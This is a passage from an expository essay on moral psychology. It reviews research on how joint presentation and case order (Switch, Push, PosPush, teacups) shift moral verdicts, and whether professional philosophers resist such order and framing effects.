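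Research on other kinds of experiment is fairly reassuring. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants in 11 standard tasks thought the researchers wanted. According to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*, answers moved by only 0.13 standard deviations on average when participants learned the hypothesis, but by 0.6 under stronger pressure. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Participants did not consistently give the answers the researchers expected, even when offered money to do so.

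The advantage of joint over separate screens is 0.27 standard deviations, about twice the typical effect of knowing the hypothesis, though strong pressure could account for all of it. The tasks may also differ in how easily participants can produce the result the researcher wants. Participants in a political survey experiment usually see only one version of the question, so they may not know how to produce that result, whereas anyone can make two ratings on one screen match.

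People may also want to appear consistent for their own sake. Paulo notes that people like to think of themselves as reliable, and that others trust them less if their moral reactions are unpredictable. Someone with this motive could give both cases the same rating without reconsidering either one.

The explanations make different predictions about what people would say a week later if they saw one of the cases alone. Someone who had found a reason to change their verdict should usually keep the new one, while someone who had only been making their answers consistent might well return to the old one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a similar test on the changes in their own study and found little sign that people had changed their ratings for reasons. People who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Only about 17%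 of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

### Does a matching pair contain fewer mistakes?

Suppose each case has a right verdict, and someone gives different verdicts on two equivalent cases, getting one right and one wrong. If they then make the verdicts match, they will have made either no mistakes or two. If they are equally likely to keep either verdict, they will still make one mistake on average. Joint presentation therefore improves verdicts of this kind only if people keep the right one more than half the time.

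The 2026 experiment does not show whether people's judgments became more accurate. Changing a pair of ratings from 2 and 5 to either 2 and 2 or 5 and 5 improves the inconsistency score by the same three points. The researchers argue that people's moral judgments should not be dismissed as unreliable merely because their first responses are often flawed, since people can improve them when they get another chance. Without a further argument, the experiment supports this only if "improve" means "make more consistent".

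Part of that argument could rest on the fluctuation in people's ratings. If someone gives one case a 3 and its equivalent a 5 only because their ratings vary from moment to moment, a 4 for both will usually be closer to their settled opinion, because random errors partly cancel out. They would lose this benefit if they copied the 5 onto both cases. We can't tell from the reported averages how often people compromised and how often they copied. A rating closer to someone's settled opinion is also only a more accurate record of what they think, and the opinion itself may be mistaken.

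A stronger reason to trust joint verdicts is that people can use the comparison to reason about the cases. Someone who considers the pond and the famine together can ask whether distance matters and test the answer on a third case. Many philosophers use a similar method, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels, in a definition that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote, describes it as "working back and forth" between judgments about cases, the principles behind them and more general theoretical considerations. Philosophers may revise any of these until they all fit together.

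Joint presentation makes reflective equilibrium easier to begin, because people have to consider both verdicts to adjust them to each other. But matching two ratings is a very small part of the method. A participant who changes a 5 to a 2 may not have thought of a principle or tested one on other cases. Critics also object that people can reach a coherent set of views by starting from shared prejudices. Making two verdicts consistent would not correct a bias that affected both in the same direction.

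### When comparison misleads

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about both formats in consumer choice, politics and law, thinks neither is reliable. People who see one option may neglect features that are hard to evaluate alone, such as the distortion ratings of the CD players. But people who see two may give too much weight to the most obvious difference between them. A shopper who compares two televisions side by side, for example, might pay extra for a slightly sharper picture and never notice the difference at home.

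Something similar could happen with moral cases. If two patients aged 61 and 63 need the same treatment, a reader who sees them side by side may take the two-year difference as a reason to favour the younger one, although neither age would have affected the reader's view of either patient alone. Joint presentation would then create a difference between verdicts that ought to match. As Paulo points out, moral problems usually come up one at a time, so sensitivity to small contrasts may have little to do with the judgments people make in ordinary life.

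There can be good reasons to compare cases rather than judge each as if it were the only one. A thief can complain if the same judge gave another thief a much lighter sentence for an identical crime a year earlier. A hospital with one ventilator and several patients who need it has to compare them. Sunstein concludes that the better format depends on the purpose. Even someone who faces a single problem can compare it with a case they remember or imagine, which Paulo takes moral consistency reasoning to recommend.

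The result then depends on which case they choose. Campbell and Kumar's main example is the true story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decided that they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were in Jan's position. She could not bear the thought of another family giving Marius up, saw no relevant difference between the two young men, and changed her mind.

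Marius's question made his mother think of Jan as somebody's son. A neighbour might instead have asked how she would feel if another family hid a stranger and Marius died in the reprisals. That comparison is also fair, and it supports the opposite verdict. Paulo similarly observes that handing Jan over might have been right if the case falls under a duty to protect one's family. Marius may well have led his mother to the better decision. But she reached it by comparing Jan's case with only one other, and Marius, who chose that case, had already formed a bond with Jan.

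People can also make their verdicts consistent by changing the better one to fit the worse one. Soares (2016), in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, imagines Carol, who says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When she is then asked about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of a sentence of about ten years. But she remembers her previous answer, feels that she has to be consistent, and says he should get life. Soares calls this false consistency if Carol changes her answer only to fit the earlier one, without asking why her two reactions conflicted.

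The two thefts Carol judged are a contrast pair, so it is not clear that her original sentences were inconsistent. The banker stole a thousand times as much, but Carol may have good reasons for not setting sentences in proportion to the money stolen, or she may have been too harsh on the homeless thief. Soares would have her treat the conflict as a sign that something needs investigating. She might then reduce the homeless thief's sentence and leave the banker's at ten years.

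## Why does the order of two cases change the verdicts?

People who judge Push first are less willing to divert the trolley in Switch than people who judge Switch first. Judgments of Push hardly depend on the order. Several groups of psychologists have found this asymmetry among ordinary participants, but they disagree about its cause and whether it is a mistake.

### Push lowers Switch, but Switch barely moves Push

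An early example comes from a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, who asked people to rate their agreement with the action in each of three dilemmas from −5 to 5. One group began with Switch and ended with a case in which surgeons could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Another group read the same dilemmas in reverse order. Agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the other two dilemmas barely changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill used a broader statistical test and found nothing significant in this set. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalysed the figures and found the effect on Switch.

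Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found the same pattern in 2008 using only Switch and Push. Of the people who saw Switch first, 94% called diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% of those who saw Push first. Slightly under half accepted pushing in both orders.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. Everyone judged five trolley cases in which a railway employee could save three workers, but a stranger would die as a result. Half the participants started with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half saw the reverse order. The three cases in between changed the details gradually. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the employee should act. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first, with a majority in favor of diverting the trolley, and 2.68 when it came last, with a majority against. Push averaged 2.16 in both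 orders.

The effect may have been so large because no single step between neighbouring cases gave people an obvious reason to change their verdict. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) used only two cases and found a smaller drop for Switch, from 4.40 to 3.51. Push averaged 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 when it came second.

### Agreement depends on which case comes first

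The asymmetry also changes how often the two verdicts match. If a rating of 4 or more counts as approval, 20 of the 25 people in Göttingen who started with Push disapproved of pushing, and 17 of those also disapproved of acting in Switch. The other five approved in both cases, so 22 pairs of verdicts matched (88%). Of the 25 who started with Switch, 17 approved of diverting the trolley, but only six of those then approved of pushing. The other eight disapproved in both cases, so 14 pairs matched (56%).

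Wiegmann and colleagues also asked 100 other students to judge one case each, with 20 students per case. Of those who judged Switch, 85% approved of acting, compared with 20% of those who judged Push. If people judging both cases approved at these rates, at most 35% could give both the same verdict, though the samples are too small for the exact figures to mean much. Still, a researcher who always presented Push first would conclude that most people treat the two cases alike, while one who always presented Switch first would find people almost evenly split. Order could also affect the results when a language model judges both cases in one conversation.

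### Carried-over emotion

One explanation draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that emotional reactions and deliberate reasoning compete to produce moral verdicts. People who see Push first are horrified by the thought of pushing a man to his death, and some of that feeling remains when they come to Switch. People who start with Switch think mainly about the number of lives, but Push still horrifies them when they reach it.

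If lingering horror causes the effect, it should disappear when neither case is upsetting. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tested this in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* by replacing the victims with teacups. In their version of Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and somebody can divert it onto a side track where it will smash one. In their version of Push, somebody can save five cups from a toy truck only by throwing another cup at it.

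In this study, 311 people judged whether the person should act. They found diverting the train less acceptable after judging the throwing case (Cohen's d = 0.45), and throwing a cup more acceptable after judging the diverting case (d = 0.27). Few people are horrified by the loss of a teacup, so order effects evidently do not require strong emotion. But the asymmetry found with human victims was absent here, so emotion may still help explain why verdicts on Push are so hard to shift when somebody dies.

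The effect of order also depended on the question asked. When Mihailov and colleagues asked 333 other people whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no detectable difference. With human victims, people who had already judged Push were somewhat more likely to say that diverting the trolley broke a rule against killing, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = .053).

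Another of their experiments replaced the shove in Push with a remote-controlled trapdoor. People again distinguished the cases more sharply when Switch came first, but neither case's own rating changed significantly. Mihailov and colleagues count this against the emotional account, since a trapdoor is less upsetting than a shove. That inference seems hasty, because the emotional account also predicts a smaller effect from a less upsetting case.

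### A wish for consistency

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that people want to give the same verdict on actions with the same outcome, but do so only when their first verdict is firm. Someone who has firmly rejected pushing a man will then reject diverting the trolley as well, but someone who has mildly approved of diverting it will not approve of pushing just to be consistent. The teacup results fit this idea quite well, because if people have no firm view about either way of breaking a cup, each verdict can influence the other.

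Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the role of firmness by raising the number of people saved from three to 1,000. The average first rating of Push rose to 3.08, close to the middle of the scale, and that of Switch rose to 4.94. They reasoned that Switch should now influence Push and not the other way round. Instead, the average rating of Switch fell to 3.66 when it followed Push, while that of Push rose only to 3.37 when it followed Switch, which was not a significant change. However, the average first rating of Push may have been near the middle because the group included both firm opponents and firm supporters, not because individuals were unsure. The ratings of Push were quite spread out, and nobody asked the participants how confident they were.

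Wiegmann and Okan's *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (2012), as Wiegmann and Waldmann recount, found that judging Push first lowered approval of diverting the trolley even when this would save a hundred people. That result is harder to explain by a wish to treat equal outcomes equally. Perhaps people generalise from the reason they gave themselves in Push. Wiegmann and colleagues point out that we usually feel a need to justify forbidding something but not allowing it. Someone who rejects pushing may settle on a rule such as "never kill an innocent person" and then apply it to Switch, whatever the number of lives. Someone who approves of Switch first may not have thought of any rule to apply to Push.

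### Belief updating

The first case might also give people a reason to think differently about the second. Horne, Powell and Spino proposed in 2013 that Push weakens people's belief that they should save as many lives as possible. Most people already hold this belief, and Switch fits it, so they learn little from judging Switch. Push is a counterexample because people find that they do not want to save the most lives by every available means. They then become less sure of the principle and less willing to act on it in Switch.

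Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, found that one dilemma, a case like the organ transplant, can change what people say they believe. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, think it unlikely that people remembered their first rating of the belief and adjusted the second to suit their verdict, because the experiment placed both the dilemma and the belief among many others. The result supports one step of the explanation, but it does not show that the weaker belief lowers people's ratings of Switch. The belief and the rating could both change because people now think of the action as a killing.

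### Causal transfer

Wiegmann and Waldmann's own theory is about which part of a case people focus on. In Switch, the death is only a side effect of the rescue and lies on a separate causal path, so a reader can focus on either one. In Push, the death is a step in the causal path to the rescue, so a reader cannot focus on the rescue without considering the killing.

According to the theory, people who judge Push first focus on the path from the action to the death, then find a similar path in Switch and focus on that too. People who judge Switch first usually focus on the path from the action to the rescue, but in Push that path runs through a death, so their more favourable view does not transfer. Even when a view can transfer, it changes the second verdict noticeably only if people would otherwise have judged the two cases very differently.

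To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush. Three people stand on the track, and someone can save them by pushing them off. The trolley then continues and kills one person farther along, who would have survived if the three had stopped it with their bodies. The action, the rescue and the death again lie on a single path, but the rescue now comes first. The theory predicts that Push and PosPush will not influence each other, although people judge them very differently.

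| Pair | Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Switch and Push | Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| | Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch and PosPush | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| | PosPush | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push and PosPush | Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| | PosPush | 4.27 | 4.34 |

The rise in Switch after PosPush fits the theory but is weak evidence (p = .07 on a two-tailed test). The last pair in the table is more informative, because the other explanations all seem to predict that Push will lower ratings of PosPush. People could still feel horror at Push when they judge PosPush, they could extend a firm "no" to another action that kills one person to save three, and a weaker belief in saving the most lives should count against PosPush too. People who saw PosPush first rated it about as highly as others rated Switch, so its ratings had plenty of room to fall after Push,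 but they did not. With only 138 people in the analysis, a small drop could have gone unnoticed, though one as large as the drop in Switch is unlikely.

Wiegmann and Waldmann also found the asymmetry in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, even when the two cases came from different stories. In a further experiment, people rated each action on a scale from 1 (a killing) to 6 (a rescue). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, a shift in focus toward the killing, as the theory predicts.

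The teacup result is a problem for the theory. Throwing a cup to stop the truck has the same causal structure as pushing a man in front of the trolley, so judging the toy train first should not have made throwing more acceptable. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths may matter less when nobody's rights are at stake, but they admit they cannot explain why the effect went both ways.

In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) gave 1,023 people, most of them not lawyers, pairs of life-or-death legal cases across five studies. In one pair, a hospital patient wants to end his life there so that his organs can save two other people. He has multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. Across the studies, one verdict again changed with the order while the other stayed stable. But some verdicts became less like the verdict before them, which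 neither causal transfer nor a wish for consistency predicts. The first case might make some fact in the second stand out by contrast, but Troop and Lagnado could not reproduce the effect when they tried to draw attention to the relevant facts directly.

None of the four explanations fits all of these results. More than one may be right, since a person can simultaneously recoil from Push, settle on a rule against killing, and see Switch as a killing.

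### Do people's stated principles matter?

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, studied how the principles people endorse relate to their trolley verdicts. She asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley students, about lying, stealing, torture, murder, assassination and forced sterilisation. They could call each act never permissible (scored 0), permissible if it does more good than harm (1), or obligatory if it does more good than harm (2). Lombrozo classed people who averaged at least 0.5 as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and the rest as deontologists, who give more weight to rules and duties. The labels are loose, because somebody who thought torture, murder and lying were never permissible could still count as a consequentialist.

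A third of the participants judged only Switch and a third judged only Push. The rest saw the cases in joint presentation, reading both before rating either. Half of them saw Switch first and half saw Push first. The order still affected ratings of Switch, which averaged 4.59 on a scale from 1 to 6 among those who saw it first and 3.80 among those who saw it after Push.

Consequentialists rated the actions in both Switch and Push as more permissible than deontologists did. Only the consequentialists judged the two cases more alike when they saw them together. Deontologists rated Switch high and Push low whether they saw one case or both. Lombrozo concludes that people's principles partly shape their verdicts, perhaps because seeing the cases side by side makes a principle easier to apply.

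A consequentialist principle explains only half of this change. It gives people a reason to rate Push higher once they notice that both actions sacrifice one life to save five, but no reason to rate Switch lower, which the consequentialists also tended to do. Many of them may have been swayed by both the number of lives saved and the rule against killing. It made no difference whether people answered the questions about principles before or after the trolley cases, so they were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers. Lombrozo did not report whether the order effect itself was larger for consequentialists.

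### Are order effects mistakes?

Wiegmann and colleagues set three conditions for concluding that an order effect shows people's moral intuitions to be flawed. The factor that changes the verdicts must be morally irrelevant, it must turn approval into disapproval or the reverse, and the effect must be likely to occur outside the laboratory. They think their experiment clearly meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third.

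Horne and Livengood dispute the first condition. They distinguish updating effects, measured while people are still working through the cases, from genuine ordering effects, measured after people have seen all of them. An updating effect may come from learning. If Push gives somebody a good reason to doubt that saving the most lives is always right, it would be odd to demand that they judge Switch as though they had never read Push. Most trolley experiments ask for a verdict after each case, so they cannot rule out learning.

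There is a standard reply from probability theory. Suppose that somebody wants to know whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Call this claim *h*, and let *s* and *p* be their reactions to Switch and Push. By Bayes' rule, the odds of *h* after both cases are

odds(*h* given *s* and *p*) = odds(*h*) × P(*s* and *p* given *h*) / P(*s* and *p* given not-*h*).

The right-hand side does not depend on which reaction came first. Economists call this order independence, and research on how people revise beliefs over time has concentrated on it, according to *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025). Someone who only learns from the cases should therefore reach the same two verdicts in either order.

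People who start with Switch rate it before learning anything from Push, and the software in the Göttingen experiment did not let them go back and change a rating. The two groups' ratings of Switch could therefore differ even if everyone learned perfectly. But if learning explains the difference, people who began with Switch should want to lower their first rating after judging Push. In Göttingen, their support for diverting the trolley would have had to fall from 68% to about 32%, the level among people who judged Switch last. Researchers could test this by letting participants revise all their ratings at the end.

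Lombrozo's experiment comes closer to such a test, because everyone who saw both cases had read them before giving either verdict. If people learned only from the descriptions, the order should not have mattered, yet ratings of Switch differed by 0.79 points between the two orders. But her participants may still have learned something from answering. de Barros (2021) and a co-author proposed a Bayesian model in which each question is a small experiment that makes people reflect on their own beliefs, and this model also produces order effects. Having to say whether a man may be pushed to his death may help someone understand the case better than only reading about it.

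Order independence also assumes that the two groups have the same evidence. If Push makes Switch feel worse than it would have felt alone, people who read the cases in different orders have different reactions to reason from. They could then all follow Bayes' rule and still reach different verdicts. The order effect would not show that they reasoned badly, but it would still be a reason to doubt their reactions as evidence about right and wrong.

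Uncertain evidence is another exception. Jeffrey conditionalisation, a version of Bayes' rule that Horne and Livengood discuss, applies when people become more or less confident in evidence without becoming certain of it. Suppose that Push always leaves people 90% confident that a rule against killing applies, and Switch always leaves them 30% confident. They will end at 30% if Switch comes last and at 90% if Push does. But here the most recent case alone determines their final confidence, whereas in the trolley experiments Push still influences people when they reach Switch.

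Horne and Livengood also argue that if any sensitivity to order made a judgment untrustworthy, we would have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning. That is a good objection to rejecting every judgment that is sensitive to order, but a sceptic can reply that the size of the effect matters. We can rely on eyesight that is slightly sensitive to order and still worry about a moral verdict that changes from majority approval to majority disapproval.

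The order of cases may also affect only overall verdicts. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross based his theory on judgments about what counts for or against an action, such as the fact that it would kill somebody. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested such judgments and concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who think that framing distorts them. A person might always agree that the death counts against diverting the trolley and the rescue counts in favour, but still weigh the two differently after reading Push.

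Learning could therefore still justify many order effects in ordinary participants, though Lombrozo's result makes it harder to believe that learning explains all of them. This defence is much less plausible for professional philosophers, who have usually known both cases for years.

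## Are professional philosophers less affected by order?

Order seems to influence professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though most of them know the trolley cases well. This is awkward for moral philosophers, who often treat their reactions to imagined cases as evidence. In the organ transplant case, an example given by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) in *Moral intuitions*, most people feel that the surgeon must not kill the healthy person, and critics of act utilitarianism can count that feeling against the theory. The feeling is weaker evidence if it depends on what else the person has just read.

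### The expertise defence

When experimenters began to report such influences, nearly all their participants were laypeople, most of them American undergraduates. Philosophers could reply with the expertise defence, which holds that training makes their verdicts resistant to irrelevant influences, so flaws in students' verdicts do not discredit philosophers' use of their own. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, relays the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's analogy that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series.

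Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, separates two claims that a defender of philosophers' expertise might make. The first is that philosophers judge cases far better than laypeople, as chess masters judge positions far better than club players. An international master loses to an average club player in only about 0.6% of games, so it hardly matters that order effects influence masters too. The second is that philosophers use much the same concepts as everyone else but are better at screening out distractions. Experimenters have mostly tested the second, more modest claim, because there is no agreed way to score moral verdicts.

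There is some reason to doubt even the modest claim. Horvath points out that philosophers typically never learn that an irrelevant factor has swayed them. Chess players, by contrast, soon find out whether a move was good. In response to a similar objection, Andow (2015) argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers do get enough feedback. According to Rini, everyone in the debate seems to agree that only tests on philosophers can settle it.

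### Three kinds of case

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with non-academics. They used three kinds of paired cases. The double-effect pairs resembled Switch and Push. The action-omission pairs contrasted acts with failures to act, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one. The moral-luck pairs described the same conduct with different results, such as drunk driving that turns out harmless or fatal.

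Order affected philosophers, other academics and people outside academia by about the same amount. Philosophers gave Switch and Push the same rating 54% of the time when Switch came first and 73% of the time when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for people outside academia. Order affected philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics at least as much, with figures of 50% and 75%.

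In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog discussion of the experiment, Schwitzgebel (2012) recalled that ethicists who leaned towards consequentialism tended to show larger order effects than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. This would fit Lombrozo's finding that only consequentialists judged the two trolley cases more alike when they saw both, but Schwitzgebel was describing a trend from memory.

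### Experts on the very same cases

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a second experiment, in which they tried to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop. The researchers counted a pair as matching only if both cases got the same rating on the seven-point scale, and they left out the 2% who rated Switch as the worse action.

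| Agreement rate | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

As in earlier experiments, order had the largest effect on Switch. Higher ratings are worse on this scale, and the average for Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first, on the good side of the neutral point, to 4.2 when it came second, just on the bad side. People who had already judged Switch rated Push and Drop slightly less bad.

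Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. They spent about twice as long on each trolley case as the others did. Of those who had to wait, 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those who could answer at once. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that order influenced the participants who waited any less.

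The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect (77% of the philosophers) than among the rest. The same was true of those who said they had already held a stable opinion about them (40%) and those who claimed expertise on them (20%). Ethics specialists shifted more than the other philosophers, but that difference may be due to chance (p = .06), especially since it was one of eleven such comparisons.

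These results do not rule out a modest advantage for philosophers in general. The published percentages imply that agreement rose roughly 14 points among all philosophers, from 39% to 53%, and roughly 27 points among the other academics, from 33% to 60%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report this difference as a non-significant trend (p = .08). It is weak evidence of an advantage, because they found no such difference in the ratings of Switch itself, and in 2012 philosophers had shifted slightly more than the other groups. If expertise were responsible, one would also expect the specialists in ethics to have shifted least.

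The same participants judged the problem about 800 patients and a similar one about a nuclear accident. The philosophers were not visibly less affected by the wording than other academics. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Everyone then judged the other problem in the opposite wording, and their answers moved closer to an even split.

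The psychologist David Mandel suggests that such answers can be rational, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who see a wording second should then read it the same way, and show the same preferences, as people who see it first. Experts would also presumably know the numbers were meant to be exact.

### Do philosophers fit their principles to their verdicts?

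At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants answered a question about whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect. By then the philosophers had all read the same cases, but 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap was larger when the order of the moral-luck cases encouraged the same kind of judgment. Among philosophers whose orders both encouraged them to distinguish cases, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those whose orders both encouraged them to treat cases alike.

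Order did not affect non-philosophers' views of the doctrine, perhaps because they did not connect it with cases they had read much earlier. Schwitzgebel concluded that order had influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they had then endorsed whichever principle would justify those verdicts. If so, their training had made them better at finding justifications without making their verdicts more stable.

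Jeremy Pierce objected in a comment that this may be a good way to do ethics. Particularists, who give judgments about individual cases priority over general principles, think we should look for principles that fit those judgments. Schwitzgebel replied that somebody might well find a true principle this way, but he worried that the philosophers' endorsements depended on something they would not accept as a reason.

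In the larger experiment of 2015, order no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine. Of those who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference excludes a gap as large as the 16 points found in 2012. But the 2015 experiment had no cases about moral luck or omissions, it put the problems about disease and nuclear accidents just before the question about the doctrine, and half the participants had been told to reflect. A third of the philosophers also knew of earlier research on how philosophers answer trolley problems. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say this is too few for a useful comparison.

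The idea that philosophers choose principles to fit their verdicts therefore has weaker support than it seemed to have in 2012. One result from 2015 still suggests that they do. Philosophers who had judged Drop were more likely than those who had judged Push to say it is morally better to harm somebody face to face than in a less personal way (32% against 22%). The case they had just read evidently influenced their view of a general principle. But this may be because Push, a vivid example of harming someone face to face, reminded those who read it what such harm involves, rather than because the philosophers were defending a verdict.

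The 2015 figures also show that philosophers' ratings may not reflect the principles they endorse. When Push or Drop came first, slightly more than half the philosophers rated both cases the same, yet 62% endorsed a doctrine under which the cases differ, so at least one in seven must have done both. Perhaps some thought the difference too small to deserve a whole point on the scale. Anyone who saw only their matching ratings could easily have concluded that they rejected the doctrine.

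### Is this a fair test of expertise?

Rini objects to the 2012 experiment because the cases were so familiar. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should simply repeat the answer they settled on long ago. The order in which they read the cases on a particular afternoon should then make no difference, even if order did influence them when they first met the problem. Since it apparently did make a difference, Rini thinks we need to know why before we draw conclusions about expertise. (Famous cases cause a related difficulty in tests of language models.)

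Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have known the cases, some may have lied about their qualifications, and some may have answered too hastily to recognise the cases. Others may have recognised them but never made up their minds. In an online survey of professional philosophers, only 47.9% accepted one of the two answers to the trolley problem outright, while the rest leaned one way or gave some other response. Rini argues that none of these explanations threatens the expertise defence, which concerns the considered judgments that philosophers rely on in their work.

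The fourth explanation is that philosophers' opinions change from one occasion to another. This would be a serious problem if they did not realise it, but a philosopher who knows that their reaction to Push and Switch wavers can avoid building a theory on it. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order influenced non-philosophers' judgments less when they were highly confident in them. If philosophers' confidence is an equally good guide, they may be able to tell which of their judgments to trust.

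Rini also points out that order seems to have affected only a minority of philosophers. Support for double effect dropped from 70% to 28%, which she takes to mean that order influenced 42% of them. Like Demaree-Cotton's estimates, that figure is a minimum, because order may have pushed some philosophers in the opposite direction.

The 2015 experiment answers part of Rini's objection. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the cases, those who had to wait before answering, or those who said their opinions had been stable. These results make unfamiliarity, haste and acknowledged indecision less convincing explanations, but do not rule them out, because the subgroups were small and participants described their earlier opinions only after giving their ratings. A philosopher might also have a firm view that diverting the trolley is permissible without having a firm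 view of how good it is on a scale from 1 to 7.

Rini proposes asking the same philosophers twice, some time apart. They would say how confident they were, and could answer that they had no settled view. If confident answers still changed without the philosophers realising it, that would seriously weaken the expertise defence. Neither of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments tested this.

It is also unclear how far order influences what philosophers publish. Mike Otsuka has wondered whether it helped shape opinion about Thomson's loop case, in which the side track leads back to the main one and the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Most philosophers accept diverting the trolley in this case, perhaps because Thomson introduced it alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed a group of students a case like Push and then a new version of the loop, most of those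 who gave an opinion thought it was wrong to divert the trolley. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented trolley cases and their conclusions.

### Which other influences do philosophers resist?

Philosophers might resist some irrelevant influences even if order is not one of them. Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves, a difference psychologists call actor-observer bias. They used a story by Bernard Williams about Jim, a traveller who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Half the participants read about Jim, and the others read the same story with themselves in his place. The two versions are meant to be equivalent, since hardly any moral theory judges an act differently because the reader is the one doing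 it.

| | About the reader | About someone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obliged to shoot: students | 19% | 53% |
| Obliged to shoot: philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley: students | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to divert the trolley: philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The wording seemed to influence both groups, but in opposite directions. Philosophers asked more of themselves than of Jim, while students asked less. Only 62 philosophers took part in the experiment about Jim and 49 in the trolley experiment, and the students' trolley answers came from an earlier study by other researchers. Tobia and colleagues claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof to supporters of the expertise defence, not to have refuted it.

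The finding has not held up well. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested for actor-observer bias in a much more powerful experiment and concluded that it was probably absent in both moral philosophers and laypeople. They tested five well-known biases in all, each with its own moral case, and none was an order effect.

Philosophers and laypeople differed clearly in only some of the cases. In one, a man on a pier can divert a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should divert it depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' agreement did not. A version of the disease problem was the only one of the five cases to affect philosophers significantly by the usual two-sided test. With a more lenient one-sided test, philosophers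 showed three of the biases and laypeople showed four. Across all five cases together, both groups were clearly biased. The average effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but not significantly so.

In the preprint of this study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) count two cases in which philosophers were less biased, the shark case and the disease case. Wiegmann acknowledged in an online discussion that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons and that, of the two differences, only the one in the disease case (p = .006) would survive a correction.

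The disease result differs from that of Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found philosophers no less susceptible to this wording than other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the difference came from chance, the materials or the participants. The comparison groups may also matter, since Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with laypeople, whereas everyone in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment had a graduate degree. An advantage over laypeople could therefore come from education in general rather than from philosophy.

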